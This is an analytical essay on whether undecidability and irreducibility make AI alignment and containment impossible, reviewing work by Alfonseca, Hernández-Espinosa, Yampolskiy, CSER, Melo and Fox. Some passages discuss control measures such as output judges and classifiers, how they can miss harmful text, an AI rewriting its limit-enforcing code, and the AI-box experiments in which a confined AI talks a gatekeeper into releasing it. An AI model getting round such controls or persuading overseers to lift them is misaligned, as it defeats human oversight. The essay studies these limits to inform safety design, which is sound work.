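The paper then argues for the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can determine in advance whether a program's successor will be safe, even if we know the program is safe now. On this argument, only a system that has stopped changing what it computes could have a lasting safety certificate.

This conclusion is wrong for some of the rules the theorem covers. One such rule replaces every program with one that never returns anything, which the paper counts as unsafe. Anyone who knows that a program is safe can predict with certainty that its replacement won't be. The theorem still holds for this rule because no procedure can tell which programs were safe to begin with.

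Other rules for self-modification do make safety undecidable. Suppose a program counts as safe if it returns 0 on input 0, and the rule produces a successor that first runs the old program on input 1 and then returns 0. The successor is safe exactly when the old program halts on input 1, and knowing what the old program does on input 0 doesn't tell us whether it halts on input 1. So whether self-modification makes a system's safety undecidable depends on how the system modifies itself.

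The same paper argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because auditing a fully general system would require a fully general supervisor, which would then need a supervisor of its own.

### The proof about language-model agents

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues make a broader claim than Alfonseca and colleagues. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, they hold that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways, and that perfect alignment with human values is therefore mathematically impossible. They recommend a mixture of AIs with different aims that keep one another in check, rather than trying to align one system perfectly. The paper appeared in PNAS Nexus in April 2026, after a preprint titled *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution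 to the AI Alignment Problem*.

One of their arguments starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system leaves some true statements unprovable if it is strong enough for arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. They argue that a universal AI reasoning within such a system will encounter these statements and have to rely on heuristics or outside data, which makes its behaviour unpredictable. Systems limited to Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, are predictable but too weak for general intelligence. A larger formal system used to constrain the AI would also be incomplete.

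Incompleteness limits what a system can prove, but this does not necessarily make its actions hard to predict. For example, a program could search for a proof of whatever statement it receives and print "don't know" if it hasn't found one after a fixed number of steps. It will never find a proof of an unprovable statement, so we know in advance that it will print "don't know" for all of them.

Their other argument is a halting-problem proof, which they give in a separate document, *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*. The preprint included the same proof under the heading "Limitations". The proof concerns agents built on language models whose internal state and parameters change over time. An agent converges if its output for every input eventually settles. The problem is to determine whether an agent will converge from its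 description, initial parameters and update rules.

For any Turing machine M and input x, one can describe an agent that internally simulates M on x. The agent's outputs eventually become constant if M halts and keep changing if it doesn't. A procedure that could determine whether any such agent's outputs become constant would therefore solve the halting problem.

The proof quantifies over all agent descriptions. With $D$ for a procedure and $A$ for an agent, it establishes

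$$\neg\,\exists D\ \forall A:\ D \text{ correctly determines whether } A \text{ converges}.$$

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues then extend the result to "any LLM AI agent". Read as a claim about each agent separately, this would be

$$\forall A\ \neg\,\exists D:\ D \text{ correctly determines whether } A \text{ converges},$$

which doesn't follow and is false. A particular agent, like a single program on a fixed input, cannot defeat every procedure. Critics who doubt that undecidability binds a particular system rely on this point. It doesn't refute the result about HaltHarm, where each input raises a separate question.

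The proof also concerns convergence, which is different from alignment, and it doesn't connect the two properties. An agent can converge on always recommending poison, and a harmless agent can fail to converge because it alternates forever between two polite greetings.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that their proof makes steering an AI's behaviour impossible, but they also recommend that people and friendly AIs counteract harmful AIs, which is a form of steering. That recommendation makes sense only if the theorem permits imperfect control, and their abstract does allow for some "soft controllability".

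### What the debates tested

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also had language models debate ten ethical topics, such as euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of natural resources. In one set-up, a human tried to provoke proprietary models such as ChatGPT into changing their positions. In the other, the researchers prompted two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, to provoke other open models.

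The team analysed 1,029 comments for changes in meaning, tone and complexity. Opinions shifted much more often in the open models' comments than in the proprietary models' comments. The open models' comments formed more than 12 clusters of meaning, while the proprietary models' comments formed at most five.

The experiment's stated aim was to find out whether misalignment makes a group of AIs more resilient, and it doesn't test the theorem. Each debate ended after at most 50 comments or 45 minutes. Undecidability concerns behaviour with no time limit, so no result from these debates could count for or against it. The protocol also ended a debate early if the comments became similar enough to count as convergence. This rough test was good enough for the experiment, although a perfect test for all agents is impossible.

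The experiment also provides little evidence of unpredictability in the everyday sense. Measuring that would require forecasting the models' responses and counting the errors. The results were fairly regular, since the proprietary models stayed positive and rarely changed position. The models' partly random choice of words would also account for some of the variety.

### Predicting something smarter than oneself

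Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion without computability theory. He argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. To prove this, he supposes that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

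Yampolskiy gives the example of game-playing programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion. Its developers could predict that it would try to win, but not which moves it would make. He accepts that people can often predict the outcome of a smart system's actions, and that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. He concludes that AI can never be completely safe, though people can still make it safer.

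The argument would apply even to a machine with a small, fixed memory, so it avoids the objections about finite hardware. But it depends heavily on what "smarter" means. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, marks the proof as not rigorous and puts a question mark next to the definition of "superhuman".

The step from predicting decisions to making them is also doubtful. Someone who runs a copy of a chess program can predict the original's next move without being good at chess, provided the program doesn't choose at random. We could say that the person and the copy together are as smart as the program. The proof then holds, but only for people without a copy, and developers normally have one.

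Finally, if nobody can predict every decision, it follows only that each person will fail to predict at least one. Even a beginner can still predict the strongest chess program's move when it has only one legal move.

### Systems without shortcuts

Setting a deadline makes HaltHarm's harmfulness decidable, but prediction may still be too slow to be useful. Yampolskiy also cites Stephen Wolfram's idea that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of programs without running them, which Wolfram calls computational irreducibility.

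Many systems do have shortcuts. We can find the billionth digit printed by the machine that prints 0101… without printing a billion digits, because a billion is even and every even-numbered digit is 1. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse centuries before it happens. Wolfram claims that many systems, including some with very simple rules, have no such shortcut.

Strachey's proof, adapted to include a time limit, supports part of this claim. Suppose that, for every program and every *t*, a program F could determine in at most *t*/10 steps whether the program stops within *t* steps. We could then write a program P that runs F to predict whether P itself will stop within *t* steps, and then does the opposite. If F returns "yes", P loops forever, and if F returns "no", P stops at once, well within *t* steps. F is wrong in both cases, so no such F can exist.

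So no such shortcut works for all programs, but it is much harder to show that a particular system has none. For many systems called irreducible, the evidence is that nobody has found a shortcut, and someone still might. Physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found that, even without one, the large-scale behaviour of some of these systems is easier to predict than their details.

As an argument about real machines, irreducibility has an advantage over undecidability because it doesn't depend on unlimited memory. Even with a finite computer, the only way to find out what it will do may be to run it.

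We can predict the result of a computation on known input by running a copy ahead of time. Prediction is harder for an AI that acts in the world, because its behaviour depends on the input it receives from the world. Alfonseca and colleagues emphasise this by making the state of the world the agent's input. To predict what a chatbot will tell its users next month, we would need to know what they will ask.

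But this difficulty has little to do with universal computation. Nobody can predict exactly what a thermometer will read at noon a year from now, even though a thermometer is a very simple device.

### Undecidability without uncertainty

In physics, people usually associate unpredictability with chaos, where a tiny error in measuring the starting conditions grows until it ruins the forecast. Yampolskiy cites two papers by the physicist Moore, from 1990 and 1991, for the claim that any physical system that can be mapped onto a Turing machine is also unpredictable, though this unpredictability doesn't come from measurement error.

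One simple chaotic system, by contrast, becomes predictable if we know its starting number exactly. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at every step, and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first. If we know the starting number to only 20 binary digits, we can say whether the number is above or below one half for the first 20 steps, but not after that. If we know that it starts at exactly 1/3, we can predict it forever, because it alternates between 1/3 and 2/3.

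Exact knowledge of a system that simulates a universal machine doesn't always let us predict what the system will do. Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network is an example. It is deterministic, and we can write down each starting condition exactly. We can arrange for one of its units to reach 1 only when the simulated program halts. No procedure can determine, for every starting condition, whether that unit will ever reach 1, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem.

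This result covers all starting conditions together, and for some of them the answer is obvious. It also relies on exactness, and in a physical system slight noise would eventually corrupt the simulation, just as rounding errors do in the network. So although Moore's kind of unpredictability is stronger than chaos in an ideal system, it may be more fragile in a real one.

### Why designers may not be able to avoid universality

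If universality makes behaviour unpredictable, it may be difficult to avoid the problem by building systems that aren't universal. Gwern Branwen's catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* argues that almost any sufficiently complex system may turn out to be universal unless its designers take care to prevent it.

Its examples include image formats, which their designers intended only for storing pictures. The SVG format for vector graphics can run Rule 110, though slowly. Rule 110 is a simple universal system in which a row of cells repeatedly changes according to the states of neighbouring cells. Attackers built a virtual computer from operations in JBIG2, an image compression format, and combined it with a memory bug to hack dissidents.

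The catalogue also lists signs that a system may be universal. Systems that search for text and replace it often are, as are systems whose parts change according to the state of their neighbours. Christopher Langton suggested another sign while thinking about simple moving patterns like his ant. Patterns that never meet their own earlier output have only their internal states as memory, but those that can meet it are potentially Turing machines. A language model that writes text and then reads it back also meets its own earlier output.

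This partly supports the word "unavoidable" in the original argument. The catalogue collects successes, so it cannot show what share of complex systems are universal, and some of its entries fall short of universality. The JPEG XL image format can run Rule 110, but it appears to split images into squares at most 1,024 pixels wide, which severely limits the computation. Designers had introduced this limit to let computers decode several squares at once, but it was enough to prevent universality.

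Alfonseca and colleagues add that restricting AI would make it much less useful. Engineers can verify programs from highly restricted classes, and do so for safety-critical tasks such as train scheduling. But they argue that a superintelligence that helped with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under such restrictions, because it would need a Turing-complete language and the state of the world as input. They don't prove this. A program with a very generous time limit is certain to stop, and it can still finish any computation that people are willing to wait for.

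### The premises

Between them, the arguments from undecidability and irreducibility rest on these premises:

1. The system is universal, which means treating its memory and running time as unlimited. The irreducibility argument can do without this.
2. What the system does in the world depends on how its guest programs turn out. The ability to run them is not enough.
3. The inputs that defeat prediction will actually occur, either by chance or because someone supplies them.
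4. A prediction counts only if the method behind it is right in every case, however long the behaviour takes to appear. For irreducibility, the prediction must also arrive well before the behaviour does.
5. A result about all programs, agents or starting conditions carries over to the particular system that someone has built.
6. Designers cannot avoid universality without giving up what makes the system useful.

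Yampolskiy's argument about intelligence uses only one of these premises, that predictions must be right in every case. It also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could have made it themselves.

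## The case that undecidability does not bind a particular system

The harm-checker argument is about checkers that must be right about every program, but people who build an AI system want to know about that one system. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge raised this objection to Alfonseca and colleagues in February 2021, the month after their paper appeared.

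### One program instead of all programs

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts that no procedure can correctly predict what every piece of code will do, but argues that this doesn't make each individual program unpredictable. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, for example. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers routinely reason about specific programs, and researchers have proved an operating system's implementation correct.

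This reply works well against results about whole classes of networks. For example, *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks, but someone who has built one recurrent network doesn't need a procedure that works for all of them.

The comparison with Pythagoras' theorem is a little too reassuring, because some individual statements have no proof. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any formal system adequate for reasoning about a Turing-complete AI leaves some true safety claims unprovable. For example, a program could search through all the proofs in such a system and print a password if it finds a proof of a contradiction. If the system is consistent, the program never prints the password, but the system cannot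 prove that the program is safe because it cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger system could prove it, but there would be another safe program that the stronger system could not prove safe.

CSER claims that making a program unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, so it would probably answer that nobody writes such a program by accident. The claim seems right for programs that people write by hand.

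### When one system can run every program

The best reply to CSER keeps the system fixed and varies the input. Suppose we know all the weights of a universal neural network N, such as the Llama model in Lewandowski and colleagues' loop, with an unlimited string as its memory. Can we determine, for every prompt p, whether N halts on p?

1. Take any program M and any input x.
2. Translate M and x into a prompt p that makes N imitate M running on x. The proof that N is universal provides a mechanical recipe for this translation, and the recipe always finishes.
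3. N then halts on p exactly when M halts on x.
4. A procedure D that correctly determined, for every prompt, whether N halts on it would therefore solve the halting problem. So D cannot exist.

In symbols, with N fixed,

$$\neg\,\exists D\ \forall p:\ D \text{ correctly determines whether } N \text{ halts on } p.$$

CSER set aside arbitrary programs, but N can receive them as prompts. Studying N more closely doesn't help, because we already know everything about it. It also doesn't help us determine whether N will print a certain word, if a prompt can make N run any program and then print that word.

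Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't, and that a sensible AI would run programs that are likely to finish and help with its task. CSER compares such an AI to a person with pencil and paper, who is in effect a universal machine but has reasons for choosing one calculation over another.

That comparison is less helpful for a system that takes instructions from strangers, because they then choose the programs. Engineers may also build a universal system without noticing, as the designers of some image formats did. A stronger answer to the rejoinder is that we can still prove things about a system that is universal.

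### An interpreter that cannot print X

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs one instruction at a time. Imagine an interpreter U with unlimited memory. Its guest programs can store symbols, do arithmetic, jump from one instruction to another, and ask U to print 0, 1 or X. U repeats the following steps:

1. Read the guest's next instruction.
2. If the instruction is "stop", stop.
3. If it is "print s", print s, unless s is X, in which case print a question mark.
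4. If it is anything else, carry it out in memory without printing.

U is universal, because a guest can do any computation in memory and print the answer in 0s and 1s. So no procedure can decide, for every guest, whether U will halt.

But we can prove that U never prints X without knowing anything about the guest. At the start, U has printed nothing. Only line 3 prints anything, and line 3 never prints X. So if U has not printed X after *n* rounds, it will not have printed X after *n* + 1. By induction, U never prints X, even if the guest runs forever.

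Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, include among the questions that Rice's theorem makes undecidable whether a program ever outputs the letter X. No algorithm can answer this correctly for every program, but a proof of a few lines shows that U never outputs X.

This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, which applies only when some programs have the property and others lack it. No guest running on U can print X, so the property is trivial. For any property of the functions that guests compute, a single proof about U may settle the matter if all guests have the property or all lack it. If only some have it, no procedure can correctly tell which ones do.

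Operating systems are real examples of such hosts. An operating system runs whatever programs its users install, so it would be universal if it had unlimited memory. The verification that CSER mentions covers the operating system itself and doesn't require knowing whether the users' programs halt.

A correctness proof for a compiler has a similar form. A compiler translates programs from a language that people write into instructions for a processor, and the proof shows that, for every source program, the translation does what the source program would do. This can hold even when nobody can determine whether the source program halts, because the translation only has to halt when the source program does. The proof doesn't make the source program safe, since a correct compiler turns the source code of a virus into a working virus.

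### Which properties people care about

The guarantees we can prove for a universal system, whatever its guests do, are mostly limits on those guests, such as which symbols they can print, how much memory they get, how long they run and which files they can open. Some of these limits matter a great deal. If an AI controls a valve in a chemical plant, its operators may want a guarantee that the valve never opens more than halfway. A check like line 3 between the AI and the valve would guarantee this whatever the AI computed.

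Limits on symbols are much less useful for a system that communicates with people, because other symbols can express the same meaning. Someone who writes a guest program for U can agree with a reader that 0110 stands for X. Similarly, a chatbot that couldn't use one letter of the alphabet could still explain how to make a poison.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) mentions five experiments from 2002 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him, using only a chat interface. He succeeded in three. A system that can only send text may therefore still be able to persuade someone to remove its restrictions.

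Most of what people want from a chatbot, such as honesty or refusing to help a poisoner, depends on what its words mean and what readers do with them. It might still be possible to guarantee such behaviour if someone could write a program that recognises bad outputs, which the system could run on every output before releasing it.

### Building systems from proven parts

Melo and colleagues propose a filter of this kind as part of a larger plan in a May 2025 *Scientific Reports* article, which followed the 2024 preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Because alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI systems, they conclude that developers should build systems whose construction guarantees the properties they want, instead of trying to align an arbitrary system afterwards.

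The method starts with a finite set of components that provably have some property, and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Any system that developers build from these components with these operations also has the property. There are infinitely many such systems, but a program can list them one by one, and the way each system is built proves that it has the property.

The method works well for halting. Every addition, multiplication and activation function in a neural network takes finite time, so any finite stack of layers does too, whatever its weights. A recurrent network also halts if it runs for a fixed number of steps.

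A language model that continues until it produces a stop token is not guaranteed to stop. Developers can guarantee that it does by limiting the number of tokens, but they lose that guarantee if they let an agent call the model indefinitely. Some methods for improving reasoning prevent the model from finishing and insert the word "Wait" so that it continues.

Melo and colleagues therefore want a limit on the whole system. This could be a counter that stops everything, or a parameter inside the model that eventually forces it into a final state that no input can change. They suggest limits of about 2^80 steps and about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one carefully.

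The filter is a second program, called a judge, that receives the input and the model's output and approves or rejects the output. If the judge rejects it, the system releases a dummy reply that the judge approves. So the system never releases anything that the judge rejects, whatever the model's weights are. Line 3 of U works the same way, with the test for X in place of the judge.

The filter works even if the model never halts, because the judge then has nothing to approve and the system releases nothing. Requiring the model to halt ensures that users get an answer, but the filter alone can prevent bad answers, as long as the model can affect the world only through its answers.

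Melo and colleagues also claim that once we can decide whether a system halts, we can decide its other properties, including alignment. For a single prompt, this is right if the procedure for judging the output also halts, because we can run the system, wait for it to finish and then judge what it produced. So the reply about prompts fails for a system that always halts.

Their claim can fail if we ask about all prompts and there is no limit on a prompt's length. For any program *a* and input *i*, write a program *t* that accepts a prompt of length *n* and does the following:

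1. run *a* on *i* for *n* steps;
2. print X if *a* halted within those steps, and print 0 otherwise.

The program *t* always halts, but it prints X on some prompt if and only if *a* halts on *i*, so no procedure can decide, for every program of this form, whether it ever prints X. Melo and colleagues avoid this problem in their example by assuming that inputs have a fixed length of *L* bits, which leaves 2^*L* inputs to check. Deployed language models also have limited input length, although checking every possible input would take far too long.

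The article also suggests giving the system a reason to stop, through the utility function

$$U(t, s) = R(s) - C(t),$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and $C(t)$ is a cost that grows over time until it exceeds every possible reward. This seems circular to me as a guarantee, since it works only if the system really pursues this utility function. Whether a system pursues the objective its designers specified is the very question that the article sets out to answer. An external counter doesn't have this problem.

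Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their article restates known theorems and offers no new empirical results. They also acknowledge that a system that is certain to halt can still be misaligned, and that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

### Does the guarantee have to cover every computer?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* objects that Melo and colleagues' approach makes safety decidable only for one fixed, finite configuration of hardware. An AI that modifies itself might end up in a different configuration, so the paper argues that a guarantee has to cover every configuration.

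The objection relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof represents a Turing machine's run as a finite grid of time steps and tape squares. A first-order sentence can describe a run that ends in a halt, so some finite grid satisfies the sentence exactly when the machine halts.

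But Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about all sentences, just as Rice's theorem is about all programs. A single sentence can still have a proof that covers every finite size. For example, the proof that U never prints X works for any amount of memory.

Self-modification also doesn't necessarily take a system outside its original configuration. If an AI rewrites its own code on a computer with fixed memory, and can't change the code that enforces the limits, the whole process is still the behaviour of one finite machine. The objection is much more serious for an AI that can acquire new hardware or rewrite its equivalent of line 3.

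### Can developers build trained networks this way?

Developers can already guarantee some properties of trained networks through the architecture. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates how likely an image is to show a cat. Its training labels are all 0 or 1, but the network might still output 1.7 for a new image. If developers clip the output to the range from 0 to 1, it will stay in that range whatever training does to the weights.

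However, the clipping doesn't make the estimates accurate. A network that gives every dog a 99% chance of being a cat also stays within the range. Accuracy depends on the weights, and training doesn't assemble them from parts proven accurate.

Extending the method to accuracy or honesty would require a version of the property that applies to each small component and still holds when the components are combined. Even a property as simple as producing numbers below 10 can hold for two components but not for their sum, which could be 12. It is also unclear what honesty would mean for a single multiplication.

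For such properties, the guarantee has to come from something outside the trained network, such as the judge. This works if an ordinary program can recognise a bad output, for example a dose above the legal maximum. But no one knows how to write a program like that to recognise every text that would help a poisoner, so developers use trained networks for this too. Melo and colleagues compare their judge to Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block potentially harmful outputs of language models. They note that learned safeguards have no provable guarantee and may fail on inputs unlike their training data. We can still prove that the system never releases a text that the classifier rejects, but this doesn't rule out harmful texts that the classifier accepts.

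Training also weakens CSER's reply. Engineers can often prove things about a program because they wrote each part for a reason. With a neural network, they write the architecture and the training procedure, and training finds the weights. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who is glad that we don't have to control a black box that might as well have come from outer space. Fox worries that modern deep learning models are becoming such black boxes.

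A network that nobody understands isn't necessarily one of the programs that defeat checkers. The programs in the proofs have a special structure. They either run the checker on themselves and do the opposite of what it predicts, or wait for some other program to halt. The theorems don't establish how often training produces anything similar.

### Traits outside Rice's theorem

Fox has a different objection to Alfonseca and colleagues. Rice's theorem is about which function a machine computes, and Fox argues that many of the traits we want in AI also depend on how the machine computes it. He calls a trait semantic if any two machines that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it, and syntactic otherwise. For example, having exactly 100 states is syntactic and easy to check.

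Fox suspects that intelligence, morality and containment are all syntactic:

- If ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, people would probably consider it less intelligent, even if the answers were excellent.
- If an autonomous bus full of schoolchildren has less than a second to avoid driving off a cliff, a control program that deliberates for too long will cause a disaster.
- A machine might write secret information on its tape and erase it before giving a harmless answer. Anyone watching the tape could learn the secret, although another machine could compute the same answer without revealing it.

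He concludes that Rice's theorem cannot show these traits to be undecidable, and that Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to use it for containment.

Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to syntactic traits, but he acknowledges that this doesn't make them decidable. Adding a speed requirement doesn't seem to help much. The program *t* needs only enough time to simulate *n* steps of *a* running on *i*, so it always meets a reasonably generous time limit. Suppose we replace printing X with a quick harmful action. Then *t* is fast and harmless on every prompt exactly when *a* never halts on *i*. So no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it is always fast and harmless.

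Whether a program always meets a time limit can also be undecidable. We can change *t* so that if *a* halts on *i*, *t* exceeds the time limit instead of doing harm. Then *t* always meets the limit exactly when *a* never halts on *i*. Moyen and Simonsen (2019), in *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem*, prove a generalisation of Rice's theorem that applies to questions about time and memory, so questions outside the original theorem's scope can still be undecidable.

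Fox's own example of an undecidable syntactic trait is having exactly *n* states and halting on every input. His proof wrongly assumes that if there is a correct procedure for each *n*, a single procedure must be correct for every *n*. With a fixed tape alphabet, there are essentially only finitely many machines with *n* states, so for each *n* a finite table of answers would be a correct procedure, even if nobody knew how to fill it in.

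A simpler example that supports his conclusion is the trait of having an even number of instructions and never printing X. If a program has an odd number of instructions, we can add one that does nothing, so a checker for this trait could determine whether any given program ever prints X.

Fox also proves a sufficient condition for a syntactic trait to be undecidable. The machines with the trait are divided into two parts. A machine belongs to the semantic part if every machine that computes the same function also has the trait, and otherwise it belongs to the syntactic part. The trait is undecidable if the semantic part contains at least one machine and the syntactic part is finite but not empty.

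Fox suggests that this test might settle whether intelligence or morality is decidable, but he also conjectures that both traits require a machine to finish within some time limit. If so, his test can never apply to them. For any machine that meets the limit, we can make a slower one that computes the same function but exceeds the limit, so the semantic part is empty.

The useful part of Fox's argument is his advice to include requirements about how a machine works, not only about what it does. Designers can choose a requirement that is easy to check and guarantees the behaviour they want. For example, they could accept only programs in which every print instruction goes through a check like line 3. A checker could confirm this by reading the code, and no accepted program would ever print X. The checker would also reject many harmless programs that lack this form, but this is acceptable because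 designers need only one program that passes and does the job.

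## How hard prediction is for typical and for finite systems

A procedure that solves the halting problem must be right about every program, including programs that use unlimited memory. Practical prediction is less demanding, because a forecaster may only need to be right about most programs, and every real machine has limited memory. Being right about most programs can be easy, depending on what counts as a typical program. Halting is always decidable when memory is limited, but finding the answer may take too long to be useful.

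### Almost all programs on a one-way tape

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) proves that a simple procedure solves the halting problem for almost every program in one standard model of Turing machine. That is, the share of *n*-state programs the procedure handles approaches 100% as *n* grows.

The tape in the model has a left-hand end, and the head starts on the leftmost square. If a program moves the head left from there, the head falls off the tape and the computation ends, but this doesn't count as halting. The procedure runs a program with *n* states for *n* steps. If the program halts or the head falls off before any state has occurred twice, the procedure outputs whether the program halted. Otherwise it outputs "don't know".

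To see why "don't know" becomes rare, fill in a program's table at random:

1. Each rule picks the next state from *n* + 1 options (the *n* states and the halt state). If *n* is large, the program will almost certainly go through its first *k* steps without repeating a state.
2. The rules for a new state have had no effect on the computation so far, so they are equally likely to move the head left or right. As long as the states keep being new, the head moves as if someone were tossing a coin at every step.
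3. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a coin-tossing walk of this kind falls off the left-hand end with probability 1.
4. So choose *k* large enough for the walk to fall off almost certainly within *k* steps, and then choose *n* large enough for the program to last *k* steps without repeating a state.

Half of all programs fall off the tape at the first step, because half of the first rules move the head left. The others take longer to fall off. A random walk with equal chances of moving left or right has a 1% chance of staying on the tape for about 6,400 steps, so the theorem is about programs with enough states to run for thousands of steps without repeating one.

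The argument fails if the tape extends without limit in both directions, which is just as common a model. The head then has nowhere to fall off, and sooner or later the program returns to a state it has used before. For two-way tapes, Hamkins and Miasnikov could handle only the programs in which no rule leads to the halt state. Each of the 2*n* rules avoids that state with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), so the share of such programs is

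$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^{2n} \longrightarrow \frac{1}{e^2} \approx 13.5\%.$$

They leave open whether a procedure could do better, and they admit that it is unsatisfactory for a result in computability theory to depend on the model in this way. They also point out that a formal convention can easily change what happens "almost everywhere". For example, if we count C++ programs with syntax errors as programs that do nothing, almost every C++ program does nothing.

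*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set almost decidable if its undecidability can be confined to a negligible part of it in this way. So the undecidability of a problem doesn't imply that most of its instances are hard. But Hamkins and Miasnikov's theorem rarely helps with real programs. Nobody chooses programs by filling in tables at random, and the typical program in their model is useless. Nearly every program people use has loops, which repeat states, so their procedure would usually return "don't know".

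### Small machines that nobody can settle

Research on busy beavers considers all the machines of a very small size. The tape starts blank and extends in both directions. Let *S*(*n*) be the largest number of steps that any machine with *n* states and two symbols takes before halting. Someone who knows *S*(5) can decide whether a five-state machine halts by running it for that many steps, because a machine that is still running after that will never halt. No program can compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*, since such a program would solve the halting problem, but people can prove individual values.

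The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state champion, which takes 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the fourth value, predicted that nobody would ever prove it was the winner. An online collaboration completed the proof in spring 2024, and most of its contributors had no academic post. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which goes through 181,385,789 machines and uses a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

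Algorithms called "deciders", which can each settle whole families of machines, handled most of the cases. A typical decider looks for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and can't be left under the machine's rules. The proof that an interpreter never prints X uses the same kind of argument. No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so no step-by-step simulation could have reached the loop.

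There are about 33 billion six-state machines, after removing duplicates. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,094 of them, or about one in 30 million, remained unsettled by August 2026. (The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page gives 608 for late October, counting equivalent machines as one.) So even on two-way tapes, where the falling-off argument fails, people have been able to predict whether nearly all small machines halt, though this took years of work, including about 2,000 individual proofs.

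Some of the remaining machines encode open problems in number theory. The best known is Antihydra, which the collaboration identified in June 2024. Its behaviour is equivalent to a game in which a number n starts at 8 and a counter starts at 0. If n is even, the counter rises by 2 and n becomes 3n/2. If n is odd, the counter falls by 1 and n becomes (3n − 1)/2. The first values of n are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and 135, and the counter is at 11 when n reaches 135. Antihydra halts if the counter ever drops below 0, which happens if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

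Nobody knows how to prove that this never happens. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, an open question about a similar rule for even and odd numbers. Dos Santos and colleagues count 18 recognised six-state machines of this kind, called Cryptids, and provisionally add eleven that their system found. The system uses Google's Gemini models to propose rules for a machine's behaviour and a proof assistant to verify them.

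Yet almost everyone who has studied Antihydra predicts with great confidence that it never halts. If odd and even numbers were equally likely and came up at random, the counter would rise by an average of one half per step, and the chance of it ever falling by *h* would be about 0.618^*h*. Blanchard and colleagues use 1,073,720,885 for *h*, which makes the chance of halting about 10^−224,394,395. The numbers aren't random, and they warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict halting with certainty for a machine that provably never halts. Still, similar estimates give a clear forecast for every Cryptid on the wiki's main list except one, which has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting.

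This matters for the step from "undecidable" to "unpredictable", because we can make a good forecast that Antihydra never halts, even though a proof may be out of reach. The forecast is enough if one wants a prediction rather than a guarantee.

Antihydra also shows that it can be hard to determine whether a system ever halts, even with excellent shortcuts for predicting its behaviour. Dos Santos and colleagues give exact rules that skip many steps at once. When one of the two blocks of 1s on Antihydra's tape is a million symbols long, applying a rule once replaces about 750 billion steps. With these rules we can find out what the machine will be doing in the distant future much faster than by running it, but we can't cover the whole infinite future.

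Larger machines can encode more famous problems. A 25-state machine halts exactly when Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false, and a 744-state machine does the same for the Riemann hypothesis. 748 states are enough for a machine like the password program described earlier, which searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. CSER's view that it takes deliberate effort to make a program unpredictable fits these machines, because people designed them to be hard to predict. It fits Antihydra less well, because nobody designed it and the researchers found it by going through every machine of its size.

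### Predicting the large scale

People often want to predict only the coarse features of a system. An engineer may need the pressure of a gas but not the position of each molecule. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether coarse features stay predictable in systems that Wolfram considers irreducible. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), gives the method in full.

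They studied rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. One of them, Rule 110, is universal.

To coarse-grain a rule, divide the row into blocks of *N* cells and replace each block with a single cell, according to some projection *P*. Then look for a new rule that predicts the coarse row from the coarse row alone. If *f* is the original rule and *g* the new one, every starting row *a* must satisfy

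$$P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a)).$$

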